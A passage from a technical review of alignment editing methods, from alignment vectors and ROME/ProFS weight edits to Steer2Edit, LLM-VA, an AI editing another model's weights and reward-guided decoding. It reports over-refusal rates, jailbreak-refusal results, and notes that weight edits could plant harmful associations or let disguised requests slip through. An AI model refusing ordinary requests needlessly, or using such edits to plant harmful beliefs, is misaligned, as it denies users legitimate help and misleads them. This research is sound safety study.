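
where T is the answer's length in tokens. "95 per cent expert" therefore means that the stored expert answer scored highest for 95 per cent of the questions. The figure doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, or even whether the model would write anything similar. As a second test, Shahriar and colleagues let the model write its own answers to a sample of questions and asked GPT-4 to sort them into the three levels.

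### What the edits achieved

For comparison, Shahriar and colleagues prompted the unedited model to answer at each level. The table gives the percentage of answers at the intended level.

| Domain and intended level | λ | Stored answers: edited | Stored answers: prompted | GPT-4's verdict: edited | GPT-4's verdict: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, expert | 0.5 | 95 | 78 | 100 | 90 |
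| Medicine, generic | −0.7 | 44 | 31 | 60 | 50 |
| Medicine, avoidance | −1.2 | 84 | 15 | 75 | 30 |
| Finance, expert | 0.3 | 85 | 84 | 100 | 95 |
| Finance, generic | −0.4 | 42 | 43 | 50 | 25 |
| Finance, avoidance | −1.4 | 73 | 16 | 85 | 20 |
| Law, expert | 0.3 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Law, generic | −0.7 | 39 | 41 | 65 | 35 |
| Law, avoidance | −1.4 | 80 | 29 | 95 | 45 |

With no edit or instruction, the model already favoured the expert answer for 75 per cent of medical questions, 81 per cent of financial ones and 78 per cent of legal ones, so the positive edits could add little. Reversing a vector trained towards expertise made the model avoid expert answers far more effectively than directly instructing it to decline.

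On the main measure, the generic answer never came first on as many as half of the questions. If the leads between answers change linearly with λ, the reason may be that the generic answer wins only within a limited range of λ, and this range differs from question to question, so no single λ suits them all. Suppose that at λ = 0 the expert answer leads the generic one by 0.2, and the generic one leads avoidance by 0.7. If these leads shrink by 0.5 and 0.7 respectively for each unit that λ falls, the generic answer wins only between λ = −0.4 and λ = −1. In medicine at λ = −0.7, the expert answer still came first on 26 per cent of questions, and avoidance already came first on 30 per cent.

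The main measure probably understates how well prompting works. When the prompt told the model to avoid medical questions, the stored expert answer still scored highest for 60 per cent of them, but GPT-4 classed as expert only 15 per cent of the answers the model wrote. Even on the main measure, prompting slightly beat editing for generic answers in finance and law. GPT-4's classifications are a more natural test, and on them editing did better in eight of the nine rows and tied in the other. But all the GPT-4 percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about twenty answers per condition, so a difference of ten points would be two answers.

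The pattern also appeared in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. At the strength meant to favour it, the expert answer scored highest for 91 per cent of questions in medicine, 74 per cent in finance and 78 per cent in law. In the same order, the figures were 40, 50 and 52 per cent for the generic answer, and 68, 68 and 77 per cent for avoidance. The strengths appear to be about 0.5 for the expert answer, −0.4 for the generic answer and −1.4 for avoidance, close to those for Mistral.

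Shahriar and colleagues built another vector from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of replies labelled safe or unsafe. The share of pairs in which the edited model favoured the safe reply rose from 0.53 at λ = 0, barely above chance, to 0.93 at λ = 1. Negative values of λ gave mixed results, although a linear effect would have pushed the share well below 0.5. Even large negative values didn't make the model consistently prefer unsafe replies. Shahriar and colleagues point out that this dataset, unlike their own, has no graded levels. Whatever the cause, the result shows that subtracting a vector doesn't always reverse the effect of adding it.

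The expertise vectors were also added to a version of Mistral that already had safety training. Increasing λ from −1 to 1 for the medical vector raised the expert share by 0.81, while the safety score varied by 0.11. A vector can therefore be reused on a model closely related to the one it came from.

### Spillover between domains

Adding a task's vector should change the model's outputs only on that task's inputs, so a medical vector should change only medical answers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. In CLIP, they found little interference between tasks near the original weights, and more when the vectors' strengths exceeded 1.

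MEAV's vectors fall well short of this standard. The table shows, for each edit, the percentage of questions in all three domains for which the named answer scored highest.

| Edit | Answer | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vector, λ = 0.5 | Expert | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Financial vector, λ = 0.3 | Expert | 97 | 85 | 98 |
| Legal vector, λ = 0.3 | Expert | 100 | 100 | 100 |
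| Medical vector, λ = −1.2 | Avoidance | 84 | 77 | 74 |
| Financial vector, λ = −1.4 | Avoidance | 42 | 73 | 29 |
| Legal vector, λ = −1.4 | Avoidance | 22 | 37 | 80 |

At positive strengths the three vectors are nearly interchangeable, and the financial one raises expertise more in medicine and law than in finance. They seem to have captured a general habit of answering in detail, which isn't surprising, since one model wrote all the answers from the same three sets of instructions, with only the domain changed. At negative strengths the effects of the financial and legal vectors are more confined to their own domains, but the medical vector makes the model avoid financial and legal questions almost as often as medical ones. If a health service used the medical vector to stop its chatbot from giving dosage advice, the chatbot might also decline to explain sick pay.

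The edits also affected general behaviour. On pairs of replies labelled for helpfulness, the unedited model favoured the helpful reply 60 per cent of the time. The medical vector raised this to 66 per cent at λ = 0.5 and lowered it to 49 per cent at λ = −1.2. Shahriar and colleagues put the change in safety at ±1 per cent, which matches the results for the medical vector. But the legal vector lowered the corresponding share for safety from 58 to 49 per cent at λ = −1.4, and the study's preprint, *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum* (Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, 2024), gave the range as ±12 per cent.

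### Three vectors at once

An organisation may want a different level in each domain, for example expert legal answers and no medical ones. Shahriar and colleagues add all three vectors, each with its own strength:

θ_edited = θ_base + αθ_medical + βθ_financial + γθ_legal

(This β is a strength, unrelated to the KL penalty.) Because the vectors interfere, nobody can choose the three numbers separately. Shahriar and colleagues tried 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations. Three domains with three levels make 27 possible targets, and for 22 of them they found a setting at which the intended level was dominant in every domain. Dominant means only that it was the commonest of the three levels. The alternative, joint training, runs DPO on data mixed for one particular target, and Shahriar and colleagues report results for both methods on four targets:

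| Target in medicine, finance and law | Strengths | Edited: % at target | Joint training: % at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, avoidance, expert | −1, −1, 0.6 | 46, 42, 78 | 100, 99, 98 |
| Avoidance, expert, expert | −1, 0.8, 0.6 | 43, 44, 80 | 100, 91, 94 |
| Avoidance, expert, avoidance | −0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 57, 56, 36 | 100, 90, 90 |
| Expert, avoidance, expert | 0.2, −0.8, −0.2 | 88, 44, 87 | 99, 100, 97 |

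In the first row, the edited model counts as avoiding financial questions, yet for 58 per cent of them it favours an answer that gives some advice. That would be unacceptable to a company with a legal reason for staying silent. In the third row, −0.4 on the medical vector produces more avoidance than −0.8 on the legal one, so a vector's strength alone does not determine how much avoidance results. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the edits generalise too broadly for fine control across domains. The twelvefold time saving they report compares the search for these weaker settings with 27 joint training runs.

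### Missing comparisons

Shahriar and colleagues didn't test reward-guided decoding, so their results don't show whether it would have been more accurate than editing or less prone to spillover. They chose prompting as a baseline because, they argued, existing editing methods offer no control at the time of use. But the strength of a task arithmetic edit has been adjustable since 2022. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, also use differences between models trained on contrasting styles to set how strongly a style appears.

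The DPO run behind each MEAV vector pushed the model towards expertise that it mostly already had. An obvious control would have been to rank avoidance first, using the same answers and still only one run per domain. The useful edits would then have had positive strengths, with a trained model at λ = 1 instead of an untested one at −1.2.

### Preference vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, do train in both directions. They use PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs carry separate labels for the more helpful and the more harmless reply. From one base model they train four models by DPO: one to be helpful, one to be unhelpful, one to be harmless and one to be harmful. The unwanted models need no new data, since swapping the two replies in each pair is enough. Each preference vector is the difference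 between two opposites:

φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

θ_edited = θ_base + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless

The strengths η₁ and η₂ do the job of λ, and both are 1 in the main tests.

Liang and colleagues compared the result with four methods that have to balance the two aims. Reward Soup averages the weights of two models trained by PPO, one for each aim. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. BFPO is a DPO-style method that merges both sets of labels into one ranking, and the last baseline is ordinary DPO with labels that put safety first. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o marked the answers out of ten, and also estimated how far each model refused 817 ordinary factual questions, from 0 for never to 1 for always:

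| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.10 |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.19 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.21 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.07 |
| DPO, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.07 |

Adding the vectors produced the most helpful model, which came fairly close to the reinforcement-learning methods on harmlessness, with half as many needless refusals. Human volunteers who ranked answers from four of the methods reached a similar verdict. The edited model won 78 per cent of their comparisons on helpfulness, and BFPO came second with 52 per cent. On harmlessness, the edited model won 52 per cent, behind Reward Soup with 59 and Safe-RLHF with 55. On Mistral-7B, its lead in helpfulness was much smaller (4.97 against 4.90 for the nearest rival), and it scored 7.36 on harmlessness against 8.70 for Reward Soup.

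As both strengths varied between −1 and 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores changed smoothly and were highest when the strengths were near 1. Liang and colleagues also added vectors for honesty and for emotionally supportive replies. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the model with all four vectors beat the base model on every score. But going from two vectors to four lowered the reward-model scores for helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and for harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

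Their four training runs also provide the best available check on negative strengths. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient on the first training step. If the model responded linearly to weight changes, the helpful and unhelpful runs would keep changing the weights in opposite directions, and the cosine similarity between their total changes would be −1. It was between −0.65 and −0.71 in the two Llama models and −0.50 in Mistral-7B, and the values for harmlessness were slightly closer to zero. Random variation between runs can't explain the difference from −1, because repeated runs with different seeds gave nearly identical vectors, with similarities of about 0.98 or more. Subtracting a vector, as MEAV does to get avoidance, is therefore a different edit from adding one trained on the opposite preference.

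It is less clear whether the second pair of training runs is worthwhile. On Llama-3.1-8B, using only the helpful and harmless models' changes from the base gave scores of 1.45 and 1.27, compared with 2.00 and 3.25 for the full vectors. But the full vectors are also longer, because each is the difference between two opposed changes. If both changes are equally long and their cosine similarity is −0.7, the full vector is about 1.8 times as long as either one. Zheng and colleagues' results show that a longer step along one vector can be enough to raise scores, so a fair comparison would scale up the single changes to the length of the full vectors.

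The results also depend on the training algorithm. When Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, the Llama-3.1-8B edit scored higher on both preferences but refused about 70 per cent of the ordinary questions, up from 10 per cent with DPO. The PPO helpfulness vectors also varied more between random seeds, with an average similarity of only 0.26, compared with 0.999 under DPO, so a strength tuned on one PPO vector may not suit another.

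## Editing by computing the weight change directly

Creating an alignment vector requires retraining a model first, but other edits can be calculated without retraining. An engineer runs example texts through the model, records the activations, and uses them to calculate what to add to the weights. The best-known early methods of this kind corrected single facts, and newer methods for changing behaviour still use much of the same mathematics.

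### From facts to moral judgments

The feed-forward step of a layer ends with a weight matrix W. It multiplies the list of neuron activations h, and the layer adds the result, Wh, to the model's internal state. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats this matrix as a lookup table. When the model processes the subject of a fact, say "the Eiffel Tower", its neurons fire in a characteristic pattern k, and Wk holds what the model associates with that subject. Suppose v is the output that would make the model place the tower in Rome. The simplest change that produces it is

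W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

since W′k then equals v. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. For any other pattern h, the output shifts by (v − Wk) · (kᵀh / kᵀk), which is close to zero when h has little in common with k. ROME also adjusts the row so that the edit disturbs the patterns of ordinary text as little as possible.

Computing the weight change directly suits updating a fact, such as a changed telephone number, better than changing a general habit such as caution, which isn't tied to any list of subjects. Correcting facts also doesn't align a model with anyone's preferences, because a chatbot can have every fact about ibuprofen right and still give out doses that the health service would prefer it to withhold.

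In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested whether fact-editing tools could change moral judgments. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. Each edit replaces the usual verdict on an action with an odd one, so that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They chose odd verdicts because models already give the usual ones, and moving a model away from those is a harder test.

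Ripa and Davies compared five techniques on GPT2-XL. Of the three they class as model editing, only ROME changes the weights. SERAC sends relevant questions to a separate model, and IKE puts worked examples in the prompt. The other two involve training. LoRA trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix, and the baseline that Ripa and Davies call full fine-tuning trained only one layer. The table shows how often the new verdict ranked highest, averaged over the four theories.

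| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME's edit hardly takes effect when the action is reworded. The formula uses the pattern k from the last token of the original action phrase, and a rewording such as "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different pattern. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral judgments more diffusely than facts, and that an external add-on such as LoRA may suit them better. But an engineer can merge LoRA's matrices into the weights, so the result favours gradient training over ROME's formula and is little evidence about whether the change should sit inside or outside the original weights. Unrelated judgments barely changed under any method,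 though Ripa and Davies regard their test of this as limited. All the scores measure which word completes a short sentence, a task quite different from holding a conversation.

The same results show how fact-editing tools can do harm. ROME almost always made the model link cheating with creativity, or form a similarly odd association. Someone with access to the weights could just as easily make the model link a dangerous dose with "sensible", and someone who based an edit on a mistaken fact would do this by accident.

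AlphaEdit, a later fact editor, confines its changes to directions that a chosen set of ordinary prompts doesn't use. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The refusal rate rose only from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent, so this direct application of fact editing to behaviour clearly failed, though it edited a single feed-forward layer a third of the way up the network and a wider edit might have achieved more.

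### ProFS: removing a direction from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) has no subject to look up. It finds the directions in the activations that separate bad text from good, then stops the feed-forward layers from writing along them. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, developed it for toxic language, using pairs of toxic and harmless passages. The procedure runs separately at each chosen layer:

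1. Pass both passages of every pair through the model and record an embedding of each, a list of numbers that summarises the passage at that layer. Subtract the harmless embedding from the toxic one, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. Average the harmless embeddings to get a mean vector μ. Remove from every row the part that lies along μ: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to T. This finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much of the rows they account for. Keep the first few and form P = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …, a matrix that picks out the part of any vector lying along them.
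4. Replace W by (I − P)W.

After the last step, what this matrix adds to the internal state has no component along the removed directions. The number of directions removed matters. Uppaal and colleagues looked up which tokens each direction favoured in one layer of GPT-2 medium. The first two favoured swear words and insults, while the third favoured words like "disclaimer" and "statement", so they removed two for this model. They removed ten for models with six or seven billion parameters.

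A case with two numbers per embedding shows the arithmetic. Let the first number track common words and the second track toxicity.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Difference | After removing μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (7, 2) | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (6, 0) | (4, −1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The harmless embeddings average (4, 0), so μ points along the first axis and step 2 sets the first number of each difference to zero. The SVD then gives v₁ = (0, 1). If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the edited matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Where the layer used to add (4, 1) to the internal state, it now adds (4, 0).

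Without step 2, the SVD would work on (3, 1) and (2, 1) and return roughly (0.93, 0.36), which is mostly the common-word direction. The output (4, 1) would then become (0.18, −0.48), and the layer would lose nearly all its contribution to ordinary language. Uppaal and colleagues saw this failure in GPT-2 medium when they left the step out. Toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, but the model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 29.7 to 94.9. With the step included, perplexity was 32.5.

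### The link to DPO, and what flipped labels do

The paper's title calls ProFS a denoised variant of DPO. The argument starts from a stripped-down language model in which the logit of token y is u_yᵀWx, where x is the embedding of the text so far and u_y is a fixed vector for the token. If we leave out the softmax's normalising terms, the first gradient step on the DPO loss changes W in proportion to

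Σ (u_w x_wᵀ − u_l x_lᵀ),

a sum over the preference pairs, with w marking the preferred text and l the rejected one. DPO thus also works from differences between paired embeddings. Whatever the pairs have in common builds up in the sum, and the rest averages out slowly as the number of pairs grows. SVD extracts the common directions at once, so it should need fewer pairs.

Uppaal and colleagues checked this against the actual first-step gradients of GPT-2. The directions that ProFS found accounted for far more of those gradients than of a random matrix, especially in the later layers and when the gradient was computed from more pairs. The parallel is still loose, because the embeddings in the formula are on the input side of W, while ProFS removes directions from the output side. DPO also continues for many steps after the first, and the toxicity studies described earlier trace its effect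 to small shifts across the whole network.

The two methods differ most when labels are wrong. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its difference t into −t. In DPO's sum, a flipped pair cancels a correct one. The SVD's directions depend only on TᵀT = Σ ttᵀ, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ is the same matrix as ttᵀ, so a flip changes nothing. These are the toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs:

| Labels flipped | DPO | ProFS |
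|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

The proof has a small gap because μ is the average of whatever passages are labelled harmless. If we flip pair 2 in the example above, μ moves from (4, 0) to (5, 0.5) and the removed direction tilts by about six degrees. A tilt like this may explain the slight rise to 28.2 per cent, although runs with different samples vary by about as much.

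This robustness is also a limitation. If flipping the labels leaves the edit unchanged, the edit contains almost no information about which passage people preferred. ProFS finds what distinguishes the two sides of a pair and removes it, which works for toxicity because the aim is to have none. But suppose the health service collects pairs of detailed and cautious answers. A public helpline that prefers the cautious answers and a hospital that prefers the detailed ones would get nearly the same edited chatbot from these pairs.

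### How ProFS compared with other methods

The main comparisons used GPT-2 medium, which has only 355 million parameters, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

| Method | Preference pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity of its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | none | 48.0% | 18.5 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 19.0 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 19.0 |
| DExperts | none | 13.9% | 26.4 |

DExperts acts during decoding. It compares the token probabilities of two additional language models, one trained on harmless text and one on toxic text, and moves each choice towards the first and away from the second. These two models take the place of the reward model in reward-guided decoding. DExperts removed far more toxicity than either ProFS or DPO, but its text was much less fluent. Uppaal and colleagues also consider it vulnerable to label noise, because toxicity rose to 88 per cent when they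 swapped the two models. This test was harsher than the one used for DPO and ProFS, because the swap reverses the method completely, whereas they flipped only half the labels for the other two.

The DPO result probably understates what DPO can do. Lee and colleagues, whose data and code Uppaal and colleagues reused, trained the same model on about twelve times as many pairs and more than halved its toxicity score. The starting scores differ, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable, but with enough data DPO evidently reduces toxicity about as much as ProFS, or more. The stronger argument for ProFS is that it works with very little data. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity to 30.6 per cent, while DPO barely changed it, leaving it at 47.4. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU, and DPO took 187.

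Editing can reduce or increase toxicity, depending on which layers are changed. The score of 26.8 per cent comes from editing layers 15 to 24, the top of the network. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 1 to 10 instead, toxicity rose to 74.6 per cent, much higher than before the edit.

ProFS was also tested on broader preferences with Mistral-7B, using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies. GPT-4o mini preferred the ProFS model's replies to the original model's 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for a DPO model. On a separate safety dataset, the ProFS model's win rate over the original ranged from 56 per cent for questions about mental manipulation to 88 per cent for cybersecurity.

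A win does not always mean a safer answer. When asked about stealing colleagues' bank logins, the original Mistral explained, wrongly but harmlessly, that encryption makes it impossible. The judge chose the edited model's reply, which said that it couldn't be done, then that the user could certainly try, would probably succeed and would probably get caught.

### When a weight edit amounts to activation steering

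A rank-one weight edit can have nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector to the activations. Write the edit as Δ = s·ukᵀ, where u is a direction in the layer's output, k is a pattern in its input and s is a strength. Then

(W + Δ)h = Wh + s(kᵀh)u.

The edited layer adds the vector u, scaled by kᵀh, which measures how well the input h matches k. If kᵀh is about the same for every token, this is ordinary steering stored in the weights. If it varies, the edit steers strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, which a fixed steering vector cannot do.

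ProFS with a single direction v₁ also has this form. It subtracts the v₁ component that the layer would otherwise add, because (I − v₁v₁ᵀ)Wh = Wh − (v₁ᵀWh)v₁.

### Steer2Edit: turning a steering vector into weight changes

Sun and colleagues deliberately use the connection. For each layer, they first compute a steering vector v, which is the average output on replies that show the desired behaviour minus the average on replies that don't. For safety, the first group is refusals of harmful requests and the second is helpful answers to ordinary questions. They then give every attention head and every feed-forward neuron its own rank-one edit.

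The output direction u is v scaled to length one, so that the edit changes only the behaviour in question. The input pattern k is Wᵀv, also scaled to length one. Sun and colleagues prove that this choice makes the added push rise and fall with what the component already contributes along v. In the two-number example, where W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and v is (0, 1), k is proportional to (1, 3), so the edit strengthens or weakens the second row of W and leaves the first unchanged.

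The strength of each edit depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output:

s = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / c

Two tuned settings determine the threshold t and the divisor c. For Llama-2's attention heads, Sun and colleagues searched a range that includes t = 0.16 and c = 0.04. With these values, a component with g = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.20 gets −1, and one with g = 0.10 is unchanged. The edit strengthens components that promote the behaviour, weakens those that work against it, and leaves most unchanged.

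The next table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts refused, averaged over two kinds of attack, and the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. The steering rows give results for the setting with the highest refusal rate.

| Model | Method | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unedited | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| | Steering (AUSteer) | 87.5 | 16.0 |
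| | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Unedited | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| | Steering | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unedited | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| | Steering | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

The Qwen model became much safer with almost no loss of other abilities, but the two Llama models lost a lot, and the larger one's score on school mathematics fell from 48.3 to 26.9. Sun and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the target behaviour, which may partly explain these losses. The edited 7B model also refused 66.4 per cent of harmless requests that look risky, up from 60.1 per cent before the edit. Steering the model instead, to a similar rate of needless refusals, raised its jailbreak refusals only to 60.5 per cent, so the edit separates harmful from harmless requests better than a uniform push towards refusing.

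Truthfulness improved less. On TruthfulQA, a test that pits true answers against common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 40.3 to 53.1 per cent, while its accuracy on the ordinary tests fell from 65.8 to 62.7. The steering vector for this edit came from replies that another model, QwQ-32B, had labelled true or false. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 66 of the 408 replies differently. With Claude's labels, the truthfulness score was 50.6 per cent and ordinary accuracy was 66.3, so the method is somewhat sensitive to which model does the labelling.

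Sun and colleagues also found that edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while edits to shorten a model's reasoning made small changes to a large number of feed-forward neurons. ProFS edits only feed-forward layers, so this evidence suggests it would miss much of what governs refusals.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with only two training methods. Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour often made models refuse too much, and a rank-one version of LoRA had almost no effect. Neither method learned from preference pairs, so the study doesn't show how Steer2Edit would compare with DPO.

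### LLM-VA: tying the decision to answer to the judgment of harm

Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *LLM-VA* traces this to the way models represent whether to answer and whether a request is harmless. It uses 128 toxic and 128 harmless requests to find a direction for answering, v_a, and a direction for harmlessness, v_b, in each layer. The two directions were close to perpendicular in all 12 models tested, so moving along v_a makes a model more willing to answer any request, whether or not it represents the request as harmful.

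The edit forces a layer's output along v_a to copy its output along v_b, apart from a factor r that allows for their different scales. In the notation used here, with W multiplying the input from the left, the smallest change that does this is

Δ = v_a (r·Wᵀv_b − Wᵀv_a)ᵀ,

which again has rank one. Let v_a = (1, 0), v_b = (0, 1) and r = 1, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) as before. The edited matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (1, 3), so whatever the layer used to write about harmlessness, it now writes about answering too.

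Changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it, so the method finds the directions again and repeats the edit, up to 30 times, and keeps the version that does best on a validation set. The language model needs no gradient training, but the method requires labelled requests and some trial and error.

Across the 12 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a combined score for answering harmless requests and refusing toxic ones (F1) rose from 0.56 to 0.77, about 11 per cent higher than with the best steering method, AlphaSteer. The edited models kept 96 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks and 92 per cent on school mathematics. Models that had been too permissive, such as Mistral-7B, mostly became stricter, while Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused too much, mostly became more willing to answer.

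The test questions, 50 from each dataset, came from the same four datasets as the questions used to compute the edit. Results on five other datasets were uneven. The method also offers no way to favour one kind of error over the other, so a health service couldn't adjust the formula to reflect that it would rather refuse ten harmless questions than answer one dangerous one. The paper names healthcare as a case where this matters. The edit also makes the model's response depend more on whether it classifies a request as harmful, so a prompt that disguises a dangerous request as a harmless one may work better than before.

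### GPT-6 Astra as the editor

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT showed that a language model could work out a weight edit itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Astra's edit changed about 0.016 per cent of the weights and raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). *GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the number of changed weights as 131,072 and adds that a score for following instructions roughly tripled. Astra used no gradient descent. It could check its edits only on practice questions and never saw the test sets, according to *Self-WSP* (2026), a follow-up in which the Qwen model proposes edits to its own weights.

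Most of the gain came from making the model repeat itself less. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model repeated itself until it hit the length limit on 93 per cent of the problems, which kept its score low. After the edit, this happened on 33 per cent. The looping occurs in the model's long-form "thinking" mode, which its makers leave off by default. With that mode off, the unedited model already scores between 44 and 52 per cent. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, but that model's score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best.

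*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists several more edits to the same Qwen model, including three rank-one edits aimed at mathematics. The smallest subtracts a vector u from neuron 507's column in the last layer's feed-forward matrix. This changes the layer's output by −h₅₀₇u, where h₅₀₇ is the neuron's activation, so the edit pushes the internal state away from u whenever the neuron fires. If the neuron fires at a similar level on most tokens, the push is nearly constant, as in activation steering.

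This edit changed 1,023 of the matrix's 3.7 million stored values, while the other two changed about one million and two million. All three add a single direction to the output, so the share of weights changed is a poor measure of an edit's complexity.

*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny gradient-trained edits also stop the loops and complement the frontier model's edit. The experiments cost about $49 in rented computing. The title fits the algebra above, since a bias is a constant vector added to a layer's output. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the exercise with Claude as the editor and, as its title indicates, arrives at the same repair through different weights. This is expected if the repair is a push in a certain direction, because many components can supply that push.

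Astra worked with mathematics problems that have right answers. Nothing in the experiment represented what people prefer to read, and the work did not instill a preference. To make its chatbot more cautious with such an editor, the health service would need to give the editor a measure of caution to check its edits against, which in practice means labelled replies or a reward model.

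## Guiding each decoding step with a reward model

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) presents the simplest version of reward-guided decoding, the only one of the three methods that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most later work keeps the same outline but changes how the reward model scores an unfinished reply, which is the hard part.

### The ARGS algorithm

ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. It writes a reply as follows:

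1. Run the base model on the prompt and the prefix, and keep the k likeliest next tokens.
2. Attach each of these tokens to the prefix in turn, and let the reward model score the result.
3. Give each token v the combined score s(v) = log π_ref(v | x, prefix) + w · r(x, prefix + v), where w is the guidance weight.
4. Add the token with the highest score to the prefix. Alternatively, draw one at random with probability proportional to exp(s(v)/τ), where a lower temperature τ favours the top scorer more strongly.
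5. Repeat until the reply ends.

Logits can replace the log-probabilities in step 3, because at any one step the two differ by the same amount for every token. In the ibuprofen example, the chatbot has written "You", and the tokens "can", "should" and "must" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reward model scores "You can" at 0, "You should" at 2 and "You must" at 2.5.

| Next token | Logit | Reward | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
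|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| should | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| must | 0 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 7.50 |

Without guidance, the chatbot writes "can". It switches to "should" once w passes 0.5 and to "must" once w passes 2. The reward model scores "must" only slightly higher than "should", but a large enough w makes even that small difference outweigh the low probability the base model gives "must".

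Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good as the greedy one for 64 per cent of 300 prompts.

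The 19.56 per cent gain is now mainly of historical interest. It compares an old model's guided and unguided output, and the same reward model both guided the replies and scored them. The average score rose from about 5.7 to 6.87, but reward scores have no natural zero, so a percentage gain means little.

In a test with OPT-1.3b, ARGS also got a slightly higher reward (5.98) than retraining with PPO (5.88) or DPO (5.65). The test put DPO at a disadvantage because DPO never used the reward model that scored the outputs, whereas ARGS used it during decoding and PPO used it during training.

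Raising w too far lowered the average reward, even though a larger w gives reward more influence over the choice of each token. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours short-term gains, since a token can raise the score of the prefix and still lead to a worse reply.

### What a prefix is worth

A reward model normally learns from complete replies, but ARGS uses it to score fragments such as "You should". We can derive the correct score for a fragment from the target distribution over whole replies, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

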